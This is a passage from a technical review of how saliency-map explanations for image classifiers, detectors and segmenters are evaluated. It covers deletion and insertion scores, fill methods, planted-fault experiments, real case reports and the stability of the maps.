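where s′ is the score after hiding the top fifth of the pixels inside M, as ranked by the map. Hidden pixels get the average colour. If s falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the TDD is 0.5. There is no curve, because the measure uses only this one step.

The benchmark included four methods: Seg-Grad-CAM, the cell-by-cell gradient method of Hasany and colleagues, a masking method that hides each square of a 14 by 14 grid in turn, and a combination of the last two. Masking had the highest TDD on both datasets, but cell-by-cell gradients were the most stable and the fastest. Adding masking to cell-by-cell gradients raised TDD in all 17 runs.

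Insertion reversed the order. The measure here is the gain from restoring the top fifth of the region to an otherwise uniform image.

| Method | SBD | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 |
| Cell-by-cell gradients | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 |
| Combination | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |
| Masking | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |

Masking is the best method on deletion but the worst on insertion. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to insertion favouring broader maps, and they decline to rank methods by it. But every map restores the same number of pixels, so breadth can't be the whole reason. Smooth maps may do better because they restore connected areas, which a network can recognise more easily than scattered pieces. Results also vary widely between runs, and the study includes no significance tests.

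Another measure is meant to detect maps that assign importance to the wrong regions. It hides the top fifth of the pixels outside M and records the relative change in s, called the off-target deletion drop (ODD). Leakage is the size of the ODD divided by the size of the TDD, and lower is better.

The leakage score penalizes a map for showing that the model uses context. For example, the segmenter from Hoyer and colleagues labelled a person as a rider because of the motorbike underneath. Suppose hiding the motorbike lowers the "rider" score by 60%, and hiding the top fifth of the person lowers it by 50%. A faithful map ranks the motorbike highest outside the person and gets a leakage of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. For a map that ranks the sky highest, hiding the sky might change the score by only 1%, giving a leakage of 0.02. Lower leakage counts as better, so the second map scores far better even though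 it misses the main reason for the label.

The test always hides a fifth of the pixels outside the object, even if the map gives them almost no heat, so leakage doesn't measure how much heat lies there. A large ODD mostly shows that the segmenter reacts to the object's surroundings and that the map found the right part of them.

The ODD can be hard to interpret. For cell-by-cell gradients on Pascal VOC, its average absolute value was about 2.565 with DeepLabV3, compared with 0.265 with FCN and 0.116 with LRASPP. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so an average above 1 means that hiding the surroundings more than doubled the probability of the object's class in some images. This can happen when the segmenter had almost missed the object, because s is then close to zero and even a small increase is a large relative change. A few such images could dominate the average, even though in them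 the map had correctly highlighted what was misleading the network.

### Images unlike the training data

Like masking methods, these tests give the network images unlike its training data, so the patches may cause part of any drop in the score. The drop can also be too small. Blanking out a bird along its outline leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the network may still recognise as a bird.

One response is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker and colleagues introduced for classifiers. It greys out the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every image, so that grey patches are a normal part of the training data, then trains a new network and measures how much accuracy falls. Several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking in this test. But ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, which may learn to use evidence the original ignored. If a detector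 recognises sinks by the tap, a detector retrained on images without taps might find sinks just as well by the basin. The small loss of accuracy would then count against a map that had correctly marked the tap.

ROAD ("remove and debias") avoids retraining by replacing each hidden value with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gaps less conspicuous. A version in *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) gives each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the hidden value becomes 80 + 20 = 100 before noise. This removes hard edges, but it can also restore some of the evidence, as when a gap in the middle of a red stop sign is filled with red.

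### Changing what replaces the hidden pixels

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how the method of removing image regions affects deletion scores. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and computed deletion scores on 116 test scans with four removal methods. Two replaced the regions with black or white fills, both more extreme than any value in the test scans. The third used the scan's own darkest value as the fill. The fourth, attention masking, uses no fill and instead blocks the hidden patches inside the transformer, so the network computes its answer from the remaining patches alone.

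| Method (lower is better) | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout is a method for transformers that combines attention weights across layers and weights them by the gradient of the class score.

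With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the same maps beat random by 0.176 and 0.095, respectively. Testing only with black patches would have made all the maps look nearly useless.

Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their figures support this only weakly. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the top two methods in every column, and the differences between them are well within the 95% confidence intervals. HiResCAM is clearly worse than Grad-CAM in three of the four columns, although its cell-by-cell weighting was supposed to lose less evidence. That argument concerned convolutional networks, though, and Poolpol and colleagues tested the methods on a transformer with an accuracy of only 57%.

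They also found that part of a method's advantage can come from being given the class to explain. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random deletion order. Comparisons between detector methods have the same weakness if one method explains a single box and another explains a class in the whole image.

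Attention masking isn't available for convolutional networks. Hsieh and colleagues propose an alternative that works for both attention-based and convolutional networks, though they tested it on convolutional classifiers. They make an adversarial copy of the image, with small pixel changes that push the network away from the right answer, then replace the chosen areas of the original with the same areas of the copy. The changes are just strong enough to reduce accuracy to about chance when the whole image is replaced.

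The table compares this fill with two others on pet photographs, ImageNet pictures and brain scans. The score is the average accuracy lost by hiding 5% to 50% of the image, as a share of the accuracy lost by hiding all of it. Higher scores are better.

| Ranking | Zeros | Interpolation (like ROAD) | Adversarial copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| Plain gradient | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
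| Integrated Gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 |
| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 |

When deleted pixels are filled with zeros, deleting them in random order scores the same as following Grad-CAM, and Integrated Gradients looks best. With either of the other fills, Grad-CAM beats both gradient methods, and all three beat random order. A likely reason for the difference is that random deletion scatters holes across the image, as does following a speckled gradient map, while following Grad-CAM removes one compact area and leaves the rest looking natural.

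Filling hidden areas with zeros can still give sensible results if the test runs in both directions. Hsieh and colleagues also hid the lowest-ranked areas first, which should have little effect on the model's output if the map is right. With zeros, the difference between the two curves was 0.555 for Grad-CAM, 0.394 for Integrated Gradients and −0.001 for the random order. Adding a second direction and a random baseline is easier than inventing a better fill. However, none of the three studies of detectors and segmenters described above reported a random baseline, so readers can't tell from their figures how well a random ranking would have scored.

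The random difference should be near zero for any fill, because the first and last tenths of a random order are both random tenths of the image, and hiding either does the same damage on average. Hsieh and colleagues treat a value near zero as a sign that a fill is unbiased, so their check misses the problem with zeros shown in the table.

They also checked whether both directions ranked the methods in the same order, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With zeros as the fill, the correlation was negative for six of nine combinations of image dataset and network, with a low of −0.62. With adversarial copies, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Interpolation was the most consistent on ImageNet, at 0.76 to 0.82, but did badly on some of the brain scans. The reversal Sakib and colleagues saw between deletion and insertion may have the same cause, since their fixed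 average colour is also an unnatural fill.

Using the adversarial copy may also give misleading results, because the areas where small changes most easily fool a network are not necessarily the areas that contain the evidence it uses. The changes are designed to work together, so some of them may have little effect alone.

### Do the measures agree?

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran the largest comparison of this kind, applying 17 explanation methods and 20 measures to classifiers of images, 3D scans and point clouds. Eleven of the measures are meant to capture faithfulness, but they often produce very different results. For images, a method that combines attention with relevance propagation ranked first of 17 on ROAD but 16th on another removal measure, which removes whole image segments in turn.

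For KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients (a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines), the measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, DeepLIFT, Score-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the input, they did so in only about 27% of cases. The choice of network or dataset had little effect on how much the measures disagreed. A researcher who reports one or two measures can therefore unintentionally reach almost any conclusion about some methods.

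Even repeated findings may not hold in other studies. Hooker and colleagues found that variants of explanation methods that average over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, could improve results on ROAR, but Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from such variants.

Klein and colleagues rank the methods on every measure and report both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. This protects against choosing a convenient measure, but it doesn't make the measures valid. If several of them fill deleted regions in the same unnatural way, they can agree and all be wrong. Expected Gradients ranked near the top for faithfulness, though no method did well on every measure. Klein and colleagues say that their benchmark compares methods with one another and doesn't establish how faithful any of them is.

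Psychologists face a similar problem when they test a trait that nobody can observe directly. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their methods to examine saliency measures, and Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, describe two of the resulting tests. The first treats each image as an examiner who ranks the explanation methods, and asks whether the examiners agree. The usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha,

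α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If the images disagree 80% as much as random rankings would, α is 0.2. The method with the best average over a dataset may then be a poor choice for the next image. This matters for someone who wants to explain one missed pedestrian, because the averages in the tables above don't show how often the leading method led. The second test asks whether different explanation methods single out the same images as difficult, as they should if the difficulty lies in the model.

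A measure that passes both tests gives consistent results, which psychologists call reliability, but it can still measure the wrong thing. For example, the pointing game might rank the painted box first on almost every image.

Fresz and colleagues also develop scores that don't require hiding any part of an image. They arrange four training images in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from the target class, and calculate the share of positive heat that falls on those two. A uniform map gets 0.5. The score assumes that the other two images contain no evidence for the class. It also can't distinguish a map of the pixels the model used from a map that only covers the two target-class images.

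### Scoring masking methods by masking

In these tests, the methods that do best on detectors and segmenters make their maps by hiding parts of the image. They may be more faithful, or they may do well because the test repeats their own procedure. The overlap is closest in the segmentation benchmark, where the masking method and the TDD measure the drop in the same quantity. D-RISE weights its masks by the same similarity score that the deletion and insertion curves track.

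Results on classifiers show that a masking method's similarity to these tests doesn't guarantee it a high rank. In the image rankings of Klein and colleagues, occlusion came 12th of 17 on insertion and 15th on deletion, KernelSHAP came 16th on both, and LIME came last on both. The coarse patches these methods use may have hurt their scores more than the similarity helped.

*ODExAI* is a partly independent check on D-RISE because it tracks the class probability instead of the similarity score. D-RISE still beat G-CAME in all four settings, by 0.125 to 0.343, so its good results are less likely to come only from sharing a target score with the test. But *ODExAI* also removes pixels by blacking them out, much as D-RISE does. Repeating the comparison with interpolated pixels would show whether D-RISE's lead depends on how the removed pixels are filled in.

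## Tests with known faults, planted and real

Researchers can plant a fault in a model by adding a misleading cue to its training images. If the model learns to rely on the cue, a faithful saliency map should highlight it. This gives the test a known correct answer, which deletion scores and human outlines can't provide. But the test depends on evidence that the model uses the cue, and some experiments provide much stronger evidence than others.

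### The marker experiment

Petsiuk and colleagues planted a fault in a detector by training YOLOv3 on altered COCO images. In every training image with a fire hydrant or a stop sign, they placed a dot on an upper corner of the object's bounding box. On clean test images, average precision fell by a relative 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs. Scores for the other classes didn't fall.

The drop is evidence that the detector had learned to rely on the dot, but only partly, because it kept almost 90% of its average precision without the dot. A faithful map of a hydrant with a dot should therefore highlight both the hydrant and the dot.

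Petsiuk and colleagues then moved the dot around in test images. In one image, a dot away from the hydrant made the detector predict a second hydrant in the background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. The detector also classified the real hydrant as a bottle. The paper's main text attributes this error to the top of the hydrant looking like a bottle top, but a figure caption attributes it to the dot. When they moved the dot inside the predicted box, the box became narrower. This shows that the detector also used the dot to place the edges of the box, and it is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it comes from changing the image.

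The average map for hydrants had a bright patch in the top left corner. A developer who didn't know about the dot might have noticed the patch, but Petsiuk and colleagues knew where to look and call their analysis retrospective. They also present examples but don't report how often the maps highlighted the dot. Testing for false alarms would require a second detector, trained without dots, to see whether its maps also highlight them.

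### Four kinds of fault in a classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers. For the first, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training.

The researchers made maps with fifteen methods and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the background. Thirteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, and the paper concludes that attribution methods can reveal this kind of cue. The other two, VarGrad and another variant of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. VarGrad's rank depended almost entirely on how the researchers defined the ideal map, since it came first with 0.98 on a looser comparison that weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty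 background.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the assumption that a correct map marks only the background. They trained a model on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone. The 97% result proves that Adebayo and colleagues' network could use the background, but not that it ignored the animal, so a map that marks both could be correct.

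For the second fault, wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the heatmaps of the affected images with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The heatmaps were similar, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99, so someone looking through them for mislabelled images would probably not find any. The test for the third fault, an accidental reset of the weights, repeated the randomisation test described earlier and gave much the same result.

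The fourth fault was giving a network pictures of a kind it had never seen. When a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothes, its plain gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 with those of a network trained on clothes, but the rank correlation between the pixels was only about 0.001. The maps looked alike probably because the outline of the garment showed in both.

### Cues the user does not know about

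A developer usually doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer who receives a finished knee X-ray classifier without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class.

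To test whether a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

The table gives the SSIM between the saliency maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. For each type of image, the first column is for a faulty model and the second for a normal one.

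| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, normal | Knees, faulty | Knees, normal | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of both faulty and normal models highlight the tag. With the plain gradient on dogs, the normal model's maps were even closer to the ideal than the faulty model's. An engineer who saw a tag highlighted therefore couldn't conclude that the model relied on it. Part of the similarity may come from SSIM itself, since the ideal map for a small tag and many saliency maps are dark almost everywhere. The scores are also averages, so they don't measure what share of faulty models an engineer would catch.

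An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at images without one, so any warning would have to come from some other difference in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps from faulty and normal models on clean images. Their structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation, which suggests that its maps would give little warning. It was 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods.

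The paper concludes that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown cue. The low scores alone neither establish nor refute this. They mean that the two models' maps differed, but the maps of two normal models can also differ greatly, as Arun and colleagues found with two copies of the same X-ray classifier. Comparing two normal models would have shown how much of the difference came from the tag. In practice, the engineer has no normal model to compare with the faulty one.

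*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, and every attribution method performed poorly on it, even when the researchers knew it was there. A saliency map can mark the background, but it can't show whether the model responds to the blur or to something else there. Some real faults aren't confined to one part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, which probably affects the whole X-ray.

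They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag". It can therefore only test concepts that somebody has thought of. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the attribution methods, but missed the blur.

The researchers advise confirming a suspected cue by making saliency maps of images that contain it and explaining the class associated with it. But anyone who can name the cue can test it without a saliency map, by pasting it into other images and counting how often the model's prediction changes. The researchers used this test themselves to decide which models were faulty.

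### Forcing a model to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues planted a cue and also made it impossible for a model to do well without it. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds gave no information about the label. They then changed every image with a positive label in the same way, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignored this change would be right about half the time, so one with more than 95% accuracy must be using it.

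The researchers trained 100 networks, each with one of five changes: a watermark, blur, noise, a shift in hue or a change in brightness. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of attribution inside the region that the change affects, which should be close to 100%.

None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the changed region covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that was equally bright everywhere would have scored 40%.

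The maps often marked a watermark's location better when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A network can classify an image as negative because the corner where the watermark belongs is empty, and a faithful map should then highlight that corner. Masking methods such as LIME have trouble doing this because they can hide a watermark but can't add one. A method that explains positive classifications well may therefore still mislead people about the reasons for negative ones.

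SHAP also worked better on more visible watermarks, which people are more likely to notice without help. With the other methods, the attribution a change received was not consistently related to how visible it was.

In a further experiment, the birds kept some of their value as evidence. Suppose each image keeps its original label with a probability of 0.8. A network can then be right at most 80% of the time from the bird alone, but 100% of the time from the watermark. Guessing gives 50%. The Shapley formula divides the gain in accuracy between them:

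watermark = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

bird = ½[(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

The watermark should therefore get at least 70% of the attribution, and this minimum should fall as the birds become more informative. SHAP's attributions to the watermark did fall, but they showed no such trend for the other four changes, even though SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on an explanation method. Developers would train a model that must use a known cue, then check that the method highlights it. A team that builds detectors could adapt the marker experiment into such a test.

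Planted cues can also help to check other measures of faithfulness. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a classifier with a planted cue, on which the paper's faithfulness tests favoured a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients over the original. The paper reports that the smoothed version also exposed the cue better, though agreement on one model is weak evidence that a measure can be trusted.

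### Synthetic pictures with known answers

Computer-generated pictures give researchers more control because they can decide which parts carry information. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. A network received a picture and a question, such as what colour the small cube is, and answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The correct explanation was the outline of the object that the question was about.

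The main score is the share of a map's heat that falls inside this outline. The table shows the average score for correctly answered simple questions, first for all objects and then for large objects only.

| Method | All objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |

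Grad-CAM and the older Deconvnet did worst. The order of the other methods depends on object size, since the plain gradient comes last in the first column and second in the next. Settings also affect the scores, and using a black baseline lowered the score for Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.27. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the same score they reported, so a user without known answers should expect worse results.

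LRP's first place seems to contradict the randomisation tests, which it often fails. The best variant here counts only positive contributions in most layers, and Sixt and colleagues proved that such rules lose track of the output being explained. The results probably differ because each new question changes the network's activations. An LRP map can follow these activations to the right object even if it barely depends on which answer it is explaining. CLEVR-XAI therefore tests whether a map finds the relevant object, but not whether it separates the evidence for "red" from the evidence for "blue". Samek also helped to invent LRP, though the code and data are public, so others can check the result.

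Treating the target object as the known answer also assumes that the network uses only that object. To find the small cube, a network may have to compare it with the other objects, and a faithful map could then highlight those too. When Arras and colleagues counted heat on any object as correct, LRP and Integrated Gradients both scored above 0.90. Much of the heat previously counted as error was therefore on other objects, which the network might have used.

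*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) brings several such benchmarks together on one platform. In one, a classifier has to distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped Tetris blocks against a background of noise or photographs. In another, it sorts real brain scans by whether the artificial lesions added to them are round or irregular. The paper reports that popular explanation methods often did little or no better than random baselines and could do worse than simple edge detection.

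This result is harsh partly because the benchmarks count only the pixels of the shape or lesion as a correct explanation. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus some noise, and its neighbour contains only the same noise. A model can subtract the second pixel from the first to recover the signal, so it uses both. The second pixel, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, carries no information about the class on its own. A faithful map would highlight both pixels equally, and the benchmark would count half of that highlighting as wrong.

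Clark and colleagues are right that such a map could mislead people into thinking the noise is a sign of disease. But that would be a fault in how people interpret the map, not in its faithfulness.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compares pairs of models, one of which is meant to rely on a feature more than the other, so it doesn't need a complete correct explanation to test against. Some methods were more likely than others to give too much credit to a less important feature. Zhou and colleagues object that training a model on data where a feature predicts the label doesn't guarantee that the model uses the feature.

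*AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic test environment, which it says guarantees a valid evaluation. It concedes that such environments may look primitive next to real data and networks, and presents them as a laboratory test before a method is put to use. Failing this test is a reason to distrust a method, but a method that passes may still fail on real images such as street scenes.

None of these experiments planted a fault in a segmentation model. A direct equivalent of the marker experiment would be to add a dot beside every cyclist in the Cityscapes training images, check that the trained segmenter depends on the dot, and see whether the maps highlight it.

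### Faults found in real models

Case reports describe faults that nobody planted, so they are closer to how developers would use saliency maps. One of the most famous examples was planted, although people often cite it as a discovery. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but its training pictures had been chosen to produce that fault.

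The horse watermark is the best example of a fault that heatmaps helped find. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of a class by pattern, and one group led them to the watermark. Grouping helps because a person doesn't have to notice one odd map among thousands. The image edits described earlier then confirmed the fault.

Saliency maps, averaged this time, also revealed the sink detector's use of the tap. The evidence is weaker than for the watermark because Petsiuk and colleagues report no direct test, such as painting out the taps and running the detector again. Relying on the tap also may not be a fault, since a tap is good evidence of a sink.

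Petsiuk and colleagues also used maps to explain individual errors that were already visible from the labels. They made one map for the detector's wrong output and one for the correct output, then subtracted one from the other. In one picture, the difference suggested that an umbrella's handle had made the predicted box too large. In another, the detector had labelled a television as a microwave. They attribute this to the surroundings in the main text, but in the caption they say that the detector confused the television's panel with a microwave's. As with the hydrant and the bottle, one heatmap allowed two explanations, and only a further test could decide between them.

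For COVID-19, the maps mostly illustrated a problem that people had reason to suspect. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined chest X-ray classifiers that seemed accurate but did worse at new hospitals. The way researchers had collected the training images made shortcuts likely, and explanation methods indicated that the classifiers relied on features unrelated to the disease. The drop in performance at new hospitals confirmed that the classifiers had learned something that didn't carry over, but it couldn't show which feature was responsible. DeGrave et al. also warn that a classifier can do well at a new hospital by relying on a shortcut that works there too.

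### Flagging missed defects in a factory

In industrial inspection, heatmaps can also serve as an automatic alarm. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, trained classifiers to decide whether photographs of electronic parts show a surface defect, then used two explanation methods to look for missed defects. Grad-CAM gives different maps for "defect" and "no defect". FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers, gives nearly the same map for both and tends to mark anything that isn't background. For each part that the classifier passes as sound, the alarm calculates

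ΔIoU = IoU(G_defect, F) − IoU(G_sound, F),

where G is a Grad-CAM map, F is the FullGrad map, and a threshold has turned each map into a black-and-white mask. If the two overlaps are 0.5 and 0.1, the difference is 0.4. Any value above 0.2 sets off the alarm, because it suggests that the network responded to something like a defect even though it answered "no defect".

On the larger of two datasets, the classifier passed 906 parts, 19 of which had defects. The alarm flagged 74 parts, 10 of which had defects. By comparison, flagging every part on which the classifier's confidence was below 0.95 caught only 2 defects.

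However, the confidence rule flagged only 15 parts, compared with 74 for the heatmap rule. Under each rule, about 13% of the flagged parts had defects. A stricter confidence threshold that also flagged 74 parts might have caught as many defects as the heatmaps, or far fewer, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

A more sensitive version first alters each image slightly to make the network more likely to classify it as a defect. With a second classifier, it caught all 14 defects that the classifier had missed, and Dong and colleagues report a recall of 100%. But it flagged 645 of the 895 parts that this classifier had passed, including 631 sound ones. Flagging 645 parts at random would have caught about 10 of the 14 defects. The recall figure also leaves out the flagged parts, so it holds only if someone inspects all 645.

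In this study, the known labels of the test images showed which alarms were right. The heatmaps identified some wrong outputs but didn't reveal a shortcut or explain why the classifier had missed the defects. The models were classifiers, so the alarm would need changes to work on a detector, which may miss an object without producing any output to explain.

### Why published cases overstate success

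A list of faults found with heatmaps doesn't show how often heatmaps reveal faults. Suppose 100 teams each have a detector with a hidden fault and look through its heatmaps. If 10 teams find the fault and publish it, while the other 90 see nothing unusual, readers will know of the 10 successes and none of the 90 failures. The real proportion is unknown, because a team that misses a fault usually doesn't know there was anything to report.

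The published cases also favour faults that are easy to see in a heatmap. A watermark has a fixed place and an obvious shape, so a bright spot in the corner is enough to raise suspicion. The experiments with blurred backgrounds suggest that less visible cues are much harder to find this way, so case reports will rarely include them, however common they are in real models. A clean-looking map doesn't rule out such cues, because a model can use a feature that receives zero attribution, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies.

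False alarms are also easy to overlook. A researcher who sees a heatmap highlight a tag, then finds that removing the tag doesn't change the model's output, has no fault to report. Adebayo and colleagues could measure false alarms only because they had trained models that ignored the tag.

Andres and colleagues noted a shortage of industrial examples. This may have a similar cause, since companies have little reason to publicise faults in their own products.

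Petsiuk and colleagues searched for anomalies in COCO and found no fault, which is rare among published studies. Their detector may have had no such fault, or the maps may have failed to show it. They could have tested the second possibility by running the same search on the detector they had trained with dots, without telling the person examining the maps what to look for.

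## Stability of the explanations

A suspicious patch in a heatmap is worth following up only if recomputing the map would produce it again. Maps can change with small changes to the image, deliberate manipulation, chance or the method's settings, and two methods can give different maps of the same prediction. Some of these differences are errors, but others may be correct. Most measurements of stability come from image classifiers, with a few from segmenters and detectors.

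### Small changes to the input

A gradient can change abruptly while the score barely changes. In the earlier example y = min(x, 1), a brightness of 0.99 gives a score of 0.99 and a gradient of 1, while a brightness of 1.01 gives a score of 1 and a gradient of 0. ReLU networks have many such points where the gradient jumps, so slight noise can change a gradient map considerably without changing the prediction.

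Some methods even give different explanations after changes that don't affect the model's output. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it, so the output stayed the same. For example, a one-pixel model might compute y = 2x, which gives 6 for x = 3. If every image becomes 10 units brighter, the model y = 2x − 20 gives the same answer at x = 13. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but multiplying the gradient by the input, a common attribution method, gives 6 for the first model and 26 for the second. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 6 and 26. It gives 6 for both models only if the second model's baseline is raised to 10.

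Masking methods can be sensitive to noise too. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that LIME's explanations varied substantially after small random noise was added to the input. LIME draws its masks at random, and noise can also shift the superpixel boundaries, so the explanations may have changed without any change in what the model relied on. Running LIME twice on the unaltered image would show how much of the variation comes from the random masks.

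Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested 11 methods on three image models. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in the map that a small input change e can cause:

max ‖g(x + e) − g(x)‖, for ‖e‖ ≤ r,

where g(x) is the map for image x and r limits the size of the change. Lower values mean more stable maps. The models were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and two transformers: ViT, trained on class labels, and CLIP, trained to match pictures with text.

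| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.204 |
| IG-IDGI (Integrated Gradients with noise removed at each step) | 0.120 | 0.641 | 0.153 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.467 | 0.494 |

IG-IDGI is among the most stable methods on two of the models, but its sensitivity is about five times as high on ViT as on ResNet-50. A method that is stable on one network may therefore not be stable on another. *Position* (2026) also argues that stability depends on the combination of model and method.

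The zero for occlusion is suspicious. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to the fixed sliding window, but the window is also fixed for the transformers, where occlusion is among the less stable methods.

Masking was the least stable method for explaining segmenters in the benchmark by Sakib and colleagues. They measured stability as the average correlation between the explanation maps before and after each of five slight changes to the image: noise, brightness, contrast, blur and a horizontal flip. This measure doesn't require the segmenter's output to stay the same, so some of the instability may reflect changes in the segmentation itself.

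### Deliberate manipulation

Random noise is a milder test of stability than image changes designed to alter the explanation. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues found that, for several popular saliency methods, tiny changes of this kind could alter a classifier's saliency map without changing the predicted class. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes this lack of robustness as a common problem.

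A model's owner can also alter the model itself so that its explanation maps look harmless while its predictions on ordinary images stay practically the same. This is possible because the predictions on a set of test images don't determine the gradients at those images, which gradient methods use, or the predictions on masked images, which masking methods use.

An auditor can't treat a clean heatmap as proof that a model ignores a hospital tag or a person's skin colour, especially if the model's owner supplied the map or knew in advance which method the auditor would use. It is safer for auditors to compute their own maps, using the deployed model and images the owner hasn't seen. Changing the suspected feature and recording the output gives stronger evidence, because it is harder to hide a dependence from this test without changing the model's behaviour.

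Several defences train models to have more robust gradient maps, but they do not guarantee robustness. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* instead averages over random noise to certify that individual pixels of a map are robust to small changes in the input image. The certificate covers only changes to the image, so it does not protect against an owner who has altered the model.

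### Chance in masking methods

RISE and D-RISE give a slightly different map each time they draw new masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that RISE uses a random sample of masks to estimate the mean prediction when a given pixel is visible. If the masks are independent, the standard error of this estimate is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of masks.

In the earlier bicycle example, RISE gave each wheel 0.9 and the sky 0.7. If each part of the image is visible half the time and the masks have hard edges, the standard error of the 0.2 difference with N masks is about 1.09/√N. This is 0.11 with 100 masks, so the sky will occasionally score higher than a wheel. With 1,000 masks the error is 0.034, and with 4,000 it halves to 0.017.

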